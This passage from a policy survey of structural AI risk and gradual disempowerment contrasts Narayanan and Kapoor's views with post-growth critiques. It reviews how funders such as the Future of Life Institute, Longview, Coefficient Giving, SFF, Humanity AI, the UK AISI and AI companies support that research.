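| Early use | People make simple apps | Users have to learn, and to work safely |
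| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Electricity went through similar stages. Factory owners first used it in place of their steam engines and gained little. It took them about 40 years to discover that they could send power wherever they wanted it and rearrange the whole factory around an assembly line.

Narayanan explained the gap between capability and reliability in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at ICML that he published in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter. If an agent scores 70% because it always succeeds at the same tasks, a company can hand those tasks over to it, but if it fails unpredictably at three tasks in ten, somebody has to check all of its work. In his team's tests of models released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage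 points.

Narayanan also came close to making the disempowerment argument. He said a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government, whether or not the AI was aligned. People who worry about alignment often imagine this future and ask whether the systems would share human values. He also warned that people who use agents as black boxes will gradually give up control, and that scientists who automate peer review will let AI decide the direction of research.

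Narayanan expects politics and policy to prevent this, though he admits it will be hard. But the slow pace of change is a weak objection to a theory that is already about gradual change. Electricity eventually reached almost every factory. Extra decades would help only if people used them to protect their influence, and they may not do so if wages rise at first, as they do in Anton Korinek's simulation.

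The AI Futures Project, which wrote the rapid-takeoff scenario AI 2027, raises a different objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*: it expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overcome the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The two sides discussed their differences in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article published in Asterisk in November 2025. Narayanan replies that many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A drug trial can take ten to fifteen years and thousands of patients, even if a very capable AI designed the drug.

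Narayanan and Kapoor have since begun to test the claim about self-improvement. They give AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that people have solved but not yet published. This way, the agents can't look up the answer, and experts who know the problem can judge the work. The experts firmly rejected the agents' first papers. These results come from two early case studies and are weak evidence about models that appear next year.

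In November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a nonprofit to continue this work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticises both people who expect superintelligence to sweep institutions aside and people who treat today's institutions as fixed and try to shield them from AI. The second criticism could apply to some AI ethics scholars. AI Now, for instance, says that fighting the power of technology companies requires rejecting the industry's current course on large-scale AI, whereas STABL's founders want to reform institutions so that people can benefit from AI.

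### Could the defences concentrate power?

Narayanan has long thought that the main danger comes from people. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which he wrote with the philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, argues that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever people fear from a rogue AI, and much sooner. The three thought the greatest risks came from people who use technology to accumulate power and wealth, and that AI industry leaders were best placed to do this.

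For this reason he and Kapoor oppose some of the safety community's remedies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they argue that to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, governments might have to license each new model, restrict models that anyone can download and perhaps control where researchers work. They expect that rivals would still catch up within months, so officials would keep asking for more power. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, and encryption later became the basis of online banking.

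Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better able to withstand harm. For example, governments could help schools and hospitals find security flaws before attackers do, or screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures spread responsibility among many organisations, so no single office gains control of AI. But they require agencies to cooperate and legislators to provide money, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US federal government is poor at both.

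The 2026 essay is about misuse. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) said they should have made it clearer that resilience also matters for more diffuse risks. Narayanan's slides mention a free press and fair labour markets as things to protect, but these are goals more than plans. A hospital can fix a flaw in its software, but it's less clear what the equivalent fix would be for a citizen whose government no longer needs taxpayers.

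Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute (May 2026), that AGI does not promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy", one that could run without people. In earlier work with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, they compared large AI models to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what many people know into a form that others can use. On this view, AI joins a long line of human institutions. If they are right, the state would still need people, and one of the main routes to disempowerment would be much narrower. But a bureaucracy that needs a few thousand people could still have little reason to listen to millions of others.

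### An economy that has to grow

Other scholars blame economic growth itself. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) draw on "post-growth" economics, which holds that rich countries should pursue wellbeing within environmental limits instead of ever-higher output. They argue that competing to grow gives companies reasons to put speed before safety and to replace workers, so the economy must serve people before AI can.

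Like Kulveit and colleagues, they apply the word "alignment" to institutions, but they think the economy is already failing. They say humanity has crossed seven of nine environmental limits for a safe planet while billions of people can't meet essential needs. They also point out that poorly paid data work is concentrated in the Global South, while a few companies in richer countries keep most of its value.

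They fear that AI developed in such an economy would learn to pursue endless growth and might treat people as raw material. This is the weakest step in their argument, since developers don't train models to maximise national output. More plausibly, companies under pressure to grow will choose whichever models and uses earn the most.

Their alternative to maximising is "satisficing", which means meeting several needs well enough without pushing any single goal to the extreme. They would also cap data centres' energy use, because efficiency alone may not reduce consumption. For example, if AI halved the energy a factory used per item, but lower prices led it to make three times as many items, its total energy use would rise by 50%.

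O'Neill and colleagues also bring new data on which jobs are at risk, comparing 417 occupations using automation estimates from 2013 and 2023 and surveys of how satisfying and meaningful people found their work. In the 2013 estimates, the jobs most open to automation tended to be less satisfying. In the 2023 estimates, that relationship weakens or reverses, and teachers and therapists also look exposed. However, the 2023 figures come from the OpenAI study *GPTs are GPTs*, which counted tasks that AI could speed up. By that measure, a therapist who could write notes faster with AI is exposed even if they keep their job.

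They worry that a basic income alone would leave people without a purpose, and suggest using the gains from AI to guarantee jobs in areas such as education and mental health care. But a government could stop guaranteeing jobs at will, just as it could stop paying a dividend.

O'Neill and colleagues also see ownership as a source of power, and suggest turning the leading AI companies into nonprofits or developing AI through an international laboratory like CERN. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and adds, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." This view is closer to Gebru's than Hinton's 2023 remarks to CNN suggested.

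It can be hard to keep profit out of AI development. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 but created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for larger models. Public ownership would avoid the need for investors but give governments more control over AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor would resist. A country that capped its data centres would still have to compete with countries that didn't, so the caps would probably have to be international.

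## Which AI safety funders support this work?

AI safety funders support work on structural risk mostly under the name of power concentration. The Future of Life Institute ran a call for proposals on power concentration in 2024, and Longview Philanthropy ran one in 2026. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have larger budgets, but only a small part of their money clearly goes to people who study how AI changes institutions. Researchers who work on gradual disempowerment therefore usually have to present it as part of another problem.

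### The Future of Life Institute

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million to nonprofits and academics. Its *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* describes three outcomes it wanted to prevent: governments using AI for surveillance and propaganda, a few companies becoming more powerful than elected governments, and AI systems leaving no human in charge. The last resembles gradual disempowerment, except that the institute thought it could happen quickly. Applications closed in October 2024, about three months before *Gradual Disempowerment* came out.

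Several of the suggested topics also appeared in later proposals. One was AI assistants loyal to individuals, which Ryan Greenblatt recommended the following year. Another was how people could keep some control over their lives when their labour has no value, including ways to redistribute income other than through taxes.

The institute also said it would probably reject proposals that dismissed the rapid growth of AI's abilities or the need for safety, or that simply called for more of the existing checks on concentrated power. Those criteria might exclude a scholar who sees AGI mainly as a marketing story, and would probably exclude a lawyer who only wants stricter enforcement of current competition law. The institute was also unlikely to fund projects that treated "democratization" as just making AI widely available, or that would give power to AI systems instead of people.

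The institute chose 13 projects, nine of which appear in the table.

| Type | Projects |
|---|---|
| Journalism | The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on how AI developers gain political and military influence; CalMatters and The Markup on who controls AI and how its companies lobby |
| Law and policy | The Institute for Security and Technology, with the Institute for Law & AI, on national security in competition cases; a review of laws on AI-enabled mass surveillance |
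| Technical tools | OpenMined on paying data owners; the Center for AI Safety on safeguards for open models; Mila on defences against online manipulation |
| Measurement | Formation Research on the probability of lock-in; an index of how far AI concentrates power under different kinds of government |

The competition project is on an old subject but could still qualify because it could offer something new. Existing competition law doesn't settle what to do if, for example, breaking up an AI company would spread economic power but might weaken a military supplier, and American agencies have little guidance on such questions.

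The Center for AI Safety planned to use its award to run its own call for research on safeguards that survive retraining. Anyone can download an open model, which spreads access to AI, but they can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. If more durable safeguards worked, developers could share powerful models with less risk of misuse, and people would depend less on a few companies. But the institute warned that open models are not enough, because large companies often gain the most from them.

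The institute gives each grant's amount on a separate page. *OpenMined Foundation* (2025) lists $1,661,750, *CalMatters* (2025) $350,000, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025) $315,975 and *Formation Research* (2025) $80,300. These four awards total $2.4 million, so the other nine would have to average less than about $177,000 to stay within the $4 million ceiling. That is possible, because the institute had told applicants to expect $100,000 to $500,000 each. But OpenMined received more than three times the top of that range, so the institute was willing to depart from its own figures.

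OpenMined's project is a prototype that would let news organisations and other data owners keep their material on their own computers and charge AI companies for each query. This could strengthen a newspaper's position against an AI developer. It would do less for someone who has lost their wages and owns no valuable data, the situation that most worries disempowerment researchers. None of the nine projects in the table is about redistributing income.

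A second call, worth up to $5 million, funded organising rather than research. The Future of Life Institute argued in *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* that lawmakers underestimate public concern because concerned people are not organised. The 14 funded projects include work with trade unions in Germany and Greece, a campaign for parents, and a survey of how Buddhist groups might take part in AI safety. One project uses Talk to the City, the software for sorting public comments, with labour unions.

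Some of these projects could help workers bargain before AI makes their labour less valuable. Others aim to stop the development of superintelligence, so only part of the $5 million should count as spending on structural risk.

The institute has also continued to fund journalism. The Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026) records $487,000 for reporting on subjects including the relationship between large technology companies and governments. The institute says it has no editorial control over the reporting.

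### Longview Philanthropy

Longview advises wealthy donors and runs funds on their behalf. Longview Philanthropy directed more than $50 million in 2025, to over 50 projects on catastrophic risks, and had six people making AI grants at the start of 2026. Its call that year was about extreme power concentration. The twelve priority areas fall roughly into four groups:

| Aim | Priority areas |
|---|---|
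| Understand the danger | Foundational research; monitoring of events |
| Control the AI systems | Secret loyalties; company policies; law-following AI |
| Restrain states | Oversight of government AI; autonomous weapons; mass surveillance |
| Strengthen society | Political economy; AI tools for citizens; computing power in democracies; field-building |

Longview Philanthropy expected typical grants to be $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. Applicants had to describe their project in 300 words and explain how it would reduce the risk. Reviewers also considered the applicants' track record and judgement, the project's cost, and what could go wrong.

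Longview wanted proposals to focus tightly on how AI could give a small group extreme power, or on a defence against that. It did not want general work on AI safety, existing inequality or technology policy. On autonomous weapons, for example, it was most interested in a future army that very few people could command, and less in whether today's drones comply with the laws of war. It also told applicants not to plan around the abilities of AI in mid-2026.

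A strict focus stops established groups from relabelling their existing work. But it suits research on coups better than research on gradual disempowerment, in which nobody may end up in control. Longview also preferred projects with short feedback loops and useful results within months, which Jan Kulveit's group in Prague can't always promise. A historian studying how elites slowly lost power might do valuable work but still look like a poor candidate for funding.

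Longview is open to some work on slower change. Its political economy area covers falling wages, mass unemployment and governments that no longer depend on their citizens for revenue. Longview argues that a society that handles these problems well will find it easier to resist despotism. A researcher could therefore use Longview's money to study the intelligence curse, as long as the work also addresses who might seize power.

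A separate track offered career funding, typically for about three months, which could pay for training, living costs or a professor's release from teaching. Longview said it hoped to attract people including economists interested in taxation and redistribution. The funding would give economists time to try the subject, but it would not make journals more likely to publish the results.

The conditions also affect who can take part. Universities may charge overheads of no more than 10% of a project's direct costs. Companies can receive grants but must release the results for free before using them commercially. Longview does not fund partisan projects and can't make grants to individuals in China or India.

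The call closed on 2 July 2026, and Longview has not listed any awards on its page. Some may never become public, because Longview reports on its private funds only to their donors, which allows it to support confidential work. Secrecy may make sense for a project on detecting secret loyalties, because a plotter could study the method. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the money reached all twelve areas or mostly went to a few.

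### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant and that Coefficient funds it. The grant is nine times the maximum for the Future of Life Institute's funding call on power concentration. Redwood mostly works on alignment, but it also employs Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups. Some alignment funding may therefore support research on power without being labelled that way.

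OpenMined has also received grants for different purposes. Its smaller award, from the Future of Life Institute, was for sharing control over data. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, lists a two-year, $10.9 million grant to OpenMined for secure ways to test advanced AI models. Counting each organisation in only one category would leave out the purpose of one of these grants.

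Coefficient's most relevant recent call, in 2026, offered $10 million to $30 million for work on global health and wellbeing in a world transformed by AI. Coefficient wanted to know how AI might change health and economic development, especially in low- and middle-income countries, and how governments and institutions could prepare. One suggested topic was how those countries could adapt if AI disrupted their labour markets. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* explains that the call was not for building medical chatbots or other new AI tools.

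Anna Yelizarova fears that Bangladesh will lose export jobs, and a proposal to prepare its government for that loss would fit the call well. A general theory of how citizens lose influence would fit less well, because Coefficient wanted a credible route to practical results, such as a change in policy or a new institution.

Individuals, universities, think tanks and suitably structured companies could all apply, and Coefficient wanted to support new organisations. According to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026), grants could range from under $100,000 to $10 million. A single large grant could therefore exceed the total the Future of Life Institute offered for work on power concentration. Applications closed on 21 August 2026.

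Coefficient also funds AI governance research more generally, including through a separate call for proposals. That call may be a better fit for work on how rich countries govern AI. Governance covers many subjects besides structural risk, so Coefficient's total governance budget is a poor measure of its support for structural risk work.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. It asks outside experts, called recommenders, to estimate how much good each additional amount of money would do for each applicant. A recommender might think the first $100,000 for a small group would be very valuable because it keeps a researcher employed, but the next $100,000 would do less. Tallinn decides how much weight to give each recommender. The fund's software uses these judgements to simulate many ways of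 dividing the money, and Tallinn can make final changes.

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added two special tracks, one for fairness and one for freedom. *S-Process Tracks* defines a fair society as one where morally arbitrary facts, such as where someone was born, don't avoidably decide their chances in life, and a free society as one where people can pursue their goals without arbitrary interference from those in power. The fund thinks everyone would benefit from both values, but that people tend to treat one as left-wing and the other as right-wing. It worried that reviewers looking for consensus would neglect both, so it gave each value its own reviewers.

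Both tracks are relevant to structural risk. The freedom track covers how to avoid concentrations of authority in governments, companies or elsewhere, and the fairness track covers how AI could "empower the disempowered". Unlike Longview, the fund doesn't require fairness applicants to show that a small group might take control of everyone else.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists recommendations totaling $34.33 million, well above the fund's estimate of $10 million to $20 million. The fund had expected each special track to recommend between $2 million and $4 million, but the freedom recommenders reached $13.99 million and the fairness recommenders only $1.8 million. The difference may partly reflect how much weight Tallinn gave to each recommender's opinion.

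The freedom figure greatly overstates support for work on freedom. Recommenders could choose any eligible application, and the largest sum from that track, $1.56 million, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, best known for work on alignment and the danger of human extinction. Applicants chose for themselves whether to label their applications as targeting freedom, fairness or both. Across all recommenders, applications labeled as targeting freedom alone received $1.11 million, those targeting fairness alone received $3.6 million, and those targeting both received $10.71 million.

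Recommendations for particular groups give a clearer picture:

| Organisation | Total recommended | From the freedom track | From the fairness track |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Research, Prague | $706,000 | $689,000 | $0 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $195,000 | $0 | $195,000 |
| Forethought | $103,000 | $6,000 | $17,000 |

These three total about $1 million, or 3% of the round. A broader count would include the $777,000 the fund recommended for the Foundation for American Innovation, where Samuel Hammond works, and the $750,000 it recommended for Metaculus. But most of the grants were for general support, so the recipients could spend the money on any of their work.

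ACS did especially well. The fund had recommended only $64,000 for it a year earlier, before most of ACS's work on gradual disempowerment had appeared. Zvi Mowshowitz, who gave the 2025 paper its warmest early reception, was one of the three freedom recommenders. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative model of AI risk, was one of the three fairness recommenders, and that track's total for ACS was zero. The fund publishes only the totals for each track, so we can't tell what either of them thought of the application. But with three recommenders on a track, one enthusiast can make a large difference.

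Of the $706,000 for ACS, $306,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as outside donations arrive. The fund uses these pledges to encourage groups to find more supporters. They help groups that already have supporters who can donate, but a new group may struggle to claim the full amount.

The fairness track also supported research closer to AI ethics. All of the $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University came from the track's recommenders. Without a separate track, a funder mainly worried about extinction might well have passed over such a group.

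For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, and again budgeted $2 million to $4 million for each special track. It added separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and "human self-enhancement and empowerment". The last round takes an unusual approach to disempowerment: improving people's own abilities, especially intelligence, so that they can keep pace with AI economically. This would have to work very quickly, because AI systems are becoming more intelligent every year, while a treatment that made people smarter would first have to go through medical trials.

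### Smaller sources

The Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures want more countries to have a say in how AI develops. Astralis's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million in 2026 for work on "middle powers", influential countries other than the United States and China. These countries could use their place in the chip supply chain as leverage, or act as neutral parties that check whether others are keeping an agreement. This could prevent one or two states from controlling AI. It would not protect people from their own government, since a middle power that relied on AI income could neglect its citizens as easily as a great power could.

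The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* presents its grants as a way to counter the centralisation of computing power, talent and decision-making. The programme offers funding, office space and computing power in San Francisco and Berlin. It gives priority to AI-centred projects whose members will work there in person, so a programmer making tools for public debate has a better chance of funding than a historian of the welfare state.

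Two other safety funders may suit particular projects. The Long-Term Future Fund gives many relatively small grants, often to individuals, so a researcher might ask it for a few months' salary. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, which could include a study of how AI agents bargain on behalf of people with unequal resources.

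Much of this money comes from Tallinn and Moskovitz. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that their wealth is heavily exposed to AI, so a crash in the value of AI companies could hit several funders at once.

### Where would a study of AI income fit?

Suppose two economists and a political scientist at an American university want $400,000 over 18 months to study a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies instead of workers' taxes. They would compare oil states, model when such a government stops spending on its citizens, and design a dividend that politicians can't easily cancel. Their chances of getting funded would depend on the project's framing as well as its quality.

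| Call | Would the project fit? | What the team would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, power concentration | Yes | A new way to share income, not just higher taxes |
| Longview, power concentration | Yes, if tightly focused | How reliance on AI income could give a small group lasting control |
| Coefficient Giving, health and wellbeing | Only after a redesign | Benefits for poorer countries and a route into policy |
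| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Yes, on either special track | That it would strengthen freedom, fairness or both |
| Astralis Foundation, middle powers | Only after a redesign | How such countries could help make AI safer |
| Future of Life Institute, public engagement | No | The call was for education and organising, not economic models |

Longview's call matches the subject most closely, because its political economy area describes almost exactly this problem. The requested budget, about $267,000 a year, is well within its range. But the team would need to produce something useful early, perhaps by publishing the comparison of oil states within six months, before the model was finished. A study that only estimated how unequal incomes might become would probably fail, even if the estimate were excellent.

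The team's results could also fall outside Longview's subject, extreme power concentration. If the model showed that governments neglect their citizens and AI systems make most decisions, but that no small group ends up in control, that would be an important result about gradual disempowerment but only weak evidence about power concentration. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would be more open to such a conclusion, if a recommender found the project convincing.

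For Coefficient, the economists might replace the United States with a country that depends on garment exports and ask how its government could pay for health care if the factories closed. This study would be worthwhile, but it would answer a different question, because the original project is about a state that has plenty of money and no reason to share it, not one that may want to help its citizens but can't afford to.

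Outside the safety community, Humanity AI's *Open Call for Grants* (2026) offers $10 million in total for projects on subjects that include labour and the economy, but it requires communities to lead them. The economists would have a better case for funding if a trade union had set the question and hired them to help answer it.

Most of these calls have closed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still accepts applications year-round and can make a small early grant, usually within a month of approving a request, while the applicant waits for the next full round. That grant might pay for the comparison of oil states, but probably not for the rest of the project.

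## What do public-interest foundations, governments and AI companies fund?

Outside the AI safety community, money for work on structural AI risk comes mainly from American foundations, the British government and AI companies. Their largest pledges are far bigger than anything safety funders have offered for work on power concentration, but much of that money had no named recipients when it was announced. The foundations, government and companies usually write about democracy, jobs or "resilience" rather than using the safety community's terms, so a researcher who searches for "gradual disempowerment" would miss most of them.

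### Humanity AI

Ten American foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025 and committed $500 million over five years. They are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. According to the MacArthur Foundation, each agreed to make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security.

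The members give partly on their own and partly through a shared fund, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, which runs programmes for other donors, manages the fund. Because the members' separate grants count toward the $500 million, it is hard to tell how much of that money would have gone to similar groups anyway.

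In 2026 the shared fund announced more than $18 million in grants. About $10 million was for the open call for community-led projects. The other $8 million went to 12 organisations, and the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten awards of $500,000 each. The AI Now Institute received one for policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government. The DAIR Institute's award supports researchers who work with the communities they study, and the Center for Democracy and Technology will use its award to defend civil liberties before legislators and regulators.

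The largest award, $3 million, is for AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society on how communities can have a say in the way AI is built and used. It begins with meetings in public libraries. Together, this award and the grants to AI Now and DAIR make up half of the $8 million. All three groups study how employers, companies and governments gain power through AI. Other grants are less related to structural risk. For example, Student Defense will write guidance for colleges that adopt AI.

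The founders' stated aims partly overlap with those of safety funders. The Associated Press's *Foundations want to curb AI developers’ influence with $500 million* (2025) describes a coalition that wants to reduce wealthy developers' control over AI. John Palfrey, the MacArthur Foundation's president, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them". Longview Philanthropy's call on extreme power concentration reflects a similar concern.

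Humanity AI and Longview differ more over what counts as a good project. A union's project to help warehouse workers bargain over the software that sets their pace would fit Humanity AI's labour priority well, but Longview would want to know how it makes it harder for a small group to take lasting control. A test for secret loyalties in AI models would be easier to justify to Longview than to Humanity AI. Under "security", Humanity AI gives driverless cars and automated lending decisions as examples, and doesn't mention coups or systems that escape human control.

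Safety funders usually expect applicants to take the prospect of very advanced AI seriously, whereas Humanity AI funds AI Now, which is sceptical of talk about AGI.

Michele Jawando, president of the Omidyar Network, said at the launch that AI "is not destiny, it is design". This is close to Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's argument that people choose what technology does. The labour priority follows from this view, since the founders want AI to enhance people's work rather than replace them. But if competition pushes employers to replace people anyway, as Jan Kulveit and his co-authors expect, someone also needs to plan for that outcome, and the five priorities don't include such planning.

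### The UK's systemic safety grants

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), best known for testing AI models, also funds research on what happens once people adopt them. The government announced the institute's systemic safety programme at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, offering up to £8.5 million (UK government, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*).

The British programme uses "systemic" in almost the opposite sense to the EU's AI Act. The Act starts from what a model can do, while the programme starts from the hospitals, markets and power grids that use it. The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* says the programme's approach draws on sociotechnical research and safety engineering, two communities that seldom share a funder.

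Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the first phase would give £4 million to around 20 projects, with more money to follow in later phases. Over 300 universities, businesses and nonprofits applied. Outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose the final 20. Each project could receive up to £200,000, and AISI expected results over the following 12 months.

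The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists several of the winners under the theme of protecting workers. They study how automation affects operators' skills, develop training about AI risks for union members, and assess the risks when local governments use AI to make decisions. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London leads one project on the skills workplaces need to counter systemic risks. Researchers at Ulster University are studying AI agents in judicial decisions.

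The project on operators' skills is directly relevant to whether organisations could take decisions back from AI. But judging by their titles, only about four of the 20 projects focus on work or on decisions by courts and public bodies. Many of the others address technical problems, such as protecting private data while an AI model processes it, or checking synthetic data used to train self-driving cars.

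The government had said that the most promising projects could win further funding. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists the application window as closed and mentions no second phase. It also describes a newer Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with £5 million for AI security in general and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. AISI normally pays these grants monthly in arrears, after recipients report on agreed milestones. A university can easily wait for the money, but a small nonprofit might need savings or another funder to pay its staff until it arrives.

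### AISI's own research on society

AISI also studies the subject itself. Its Societal Resilience team monitors how people use advanced AI and assesses the risks for the British government. The team has four priorities, according to AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*:

| Priority | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Critical overreliance | An energy grid or telecoms network depends on AI that fails |
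| Emotional dependence | An AI companion manipulates a vulnerable user |
| Fraud and crime | Criminals run more convincing scams on a larger scale |
| Financial instability | Many AI agents trade in ways that cause a crash |

The team chose harms that current or near-future AI could cause and that the team could feasibly track. It collects data on AI use and runs experiments with users, and it also planned interviews and field visits. In March 2026 it published a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, according to the AI Security Institute. The team's work resembles the monitoring that Atoosa Kasirzadeh recommended, and it shares her interest in how individual harms could cascade into a wider crisis.

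Gradual disempowerment is further from AISI's priorities. If an electricity company's engineers left every decision to an AI system, AISI would be concerned that the system might fail when nobody remembered how to run the grid by hand. Kulveit and his co-authors would be concerned even if it never failed, because the company would no longer need its engineers and they would have lost their say in how it operates. A team that looks for failures could miss this loss of influence.

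The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* includes threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market. It also emphasises sectors where people meet AI "in ways that they cannot necessarily control or consent to", a concern AI Now shares. A separate Human Influence team studies how AI can manipulate or subtly steer people.

The UK government committed much more money in October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026) reports that the government gave AISI another £120 million and allocated £23 million over three years to an AI Economics Institute that will study productivity, growth, employment and living standards. The article also mentions £10 million a year for work on jobs and industry, but does not make clear whether this overlaps with the £23 million.

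The £120 million is a poor measure of support for research on structural risk, because AISI spends heavily on testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks. The AI Economics Institute is more relevant, and its budget of nearly £8 million a year will be about twice the total for the first phase of systemic safety grants. Still, it could find that most households were getting richer even while citizens were losing influence over the state.

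### ARIA and programmes abroad

ARIA, the British agency where *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author Nora Ammann worked, funds outside research teams. Its Safeguarded AI programme supports mathematicians and computer scientists who want to prove that an AI system will behave as specified. ARIA's *Funded projects* also includes experts in "sociotechnical integration", meaning how such systems fit with the people and institutions around them. Their work could be relevant to structural risk, but the programme mainly aims to make AI systems reliable, and even a perfectly reliable system can still make its users dispensable.

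ARIA and the Canadian AI Safety Institute also support AISI's Alignment Project, a £15 million programme described in Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. The project funds research on keeping advanced AI systems under control, so it should count as alignment research rather than as Canadian or British spending on structural risk.

Governments may give more attention to AI's effects on society in future. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international statement of research priorities, makes societal resilience one of its four main areas, alongside risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, and control. Its chapter on resilience covers monitoring how AI spreads and responding to incidents. Researchers could cite the statement to persuade national funders that the subject is respectable, but it provides no grants.

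### Anthropic's two kinds of grant

Anthropic began with small grants through its Economic Futures Program, launched in 2025. They offered $10,000 to $50,000 for empirical research on AI's economic effects, plus $5,000 in Claude credits. Recipients had to share their findings within six months. Anthropic planned to make 20 to 50 grants, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*, so the total would have been at most $2.5 million, excluding credits. Anthropic is no longer accepting applications for these grants.

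In July 2026 Anthropic moved from small grants to much larger ones with a $200 million research fund. Its *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) explains that managing many small grants had proved difficult. The new fund is mainly for projects costing $5 million to $30 million, so it might pay for as few as seven projects or as many as 40. It won't directly fund anything under $1 million, and individuals can apply only through an institution.

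The economists and political scientist who wanted $400,000 to study a government that relies on AI income fit neither programme. Their request was eight times the old programme's maximum and is less than half the new one's minimum. Even the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendation for Kulveit's group in Prague was below that minimum.

The fund suits experiments that no university could easily afford. Researchers could randomly assign companies to different ways of introducing AI, including some that workers help design, and see who gains. They could pay displaced workers to work in libraries or schools, or rapidly expand a retraining programme across a state as a "fire drill" for mass job losses. Anthropic also invites comparisons of taxes on profits, computing power and automation, even though it might have to pay some of them itself.

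One experiment Anthropic suggests would give people enough unconditional income to live on for a long period and measure, among other things, whether they take part more in civic life. Of Anthropic's suggestions, this is the closest to studying political influence. But a pilot couldn't test David Duvenaud's worry about constant lobbying for larger payments, because participants can't vote to raise their own payments. Nor could it show whether a government would keep paying people whose work it didn't need.

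### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI's own grants are much smaller. In August 2026 it chose 14 projects from more than 400 responses and divided $1 million among them, an average of about $71,000 each. It also offered them up to $1 million in total in credits for its models. The recipients include think tanks from across the American political spectrum (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). The projects last six months, and the recipients will report on them in 2027.

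OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes several that bear on structural risk:

| Recipient | Project |
|---|---|
| Windfall Trust | Working groups on economic policy in the US, UK, Canada, EU and Latin America |
| European Centre for International Political Economy | Ways for people to own productive assets as AI advances |
| Progressive Policy Institute | "Livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes |
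| Tax Foundation | How AI could shift tax revenue from wages to profits |
| Yonsei University, Seoul | Whether AI can help assess how well South Korea's parliament oversees the government |

Yonsei's project is unusual among company-funded work because it studies democratic oversight rather than income. Repeating it as officials come to rely more on AI could help researchers measure lost influence. The first phase lasts only six months, so it will produce just a pilot dataset and a report.

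The grants grew out of policy proposals that OpenAI published in April 2026. OpenAI invited applicants to challenge those proposals as well as build on them, but each project still starts from one of the company's ideas.

The OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm, has committed an initial $250 million to what it calls economic futures. That is more than 60 times the Future of Life Institute's budget for its call on power concentration. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, and Divya Siddarth, who co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, wrote the plan. They come close to the disempowerment argument in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, where they warn that workers may lose bargaining power if labour's share of income falls.

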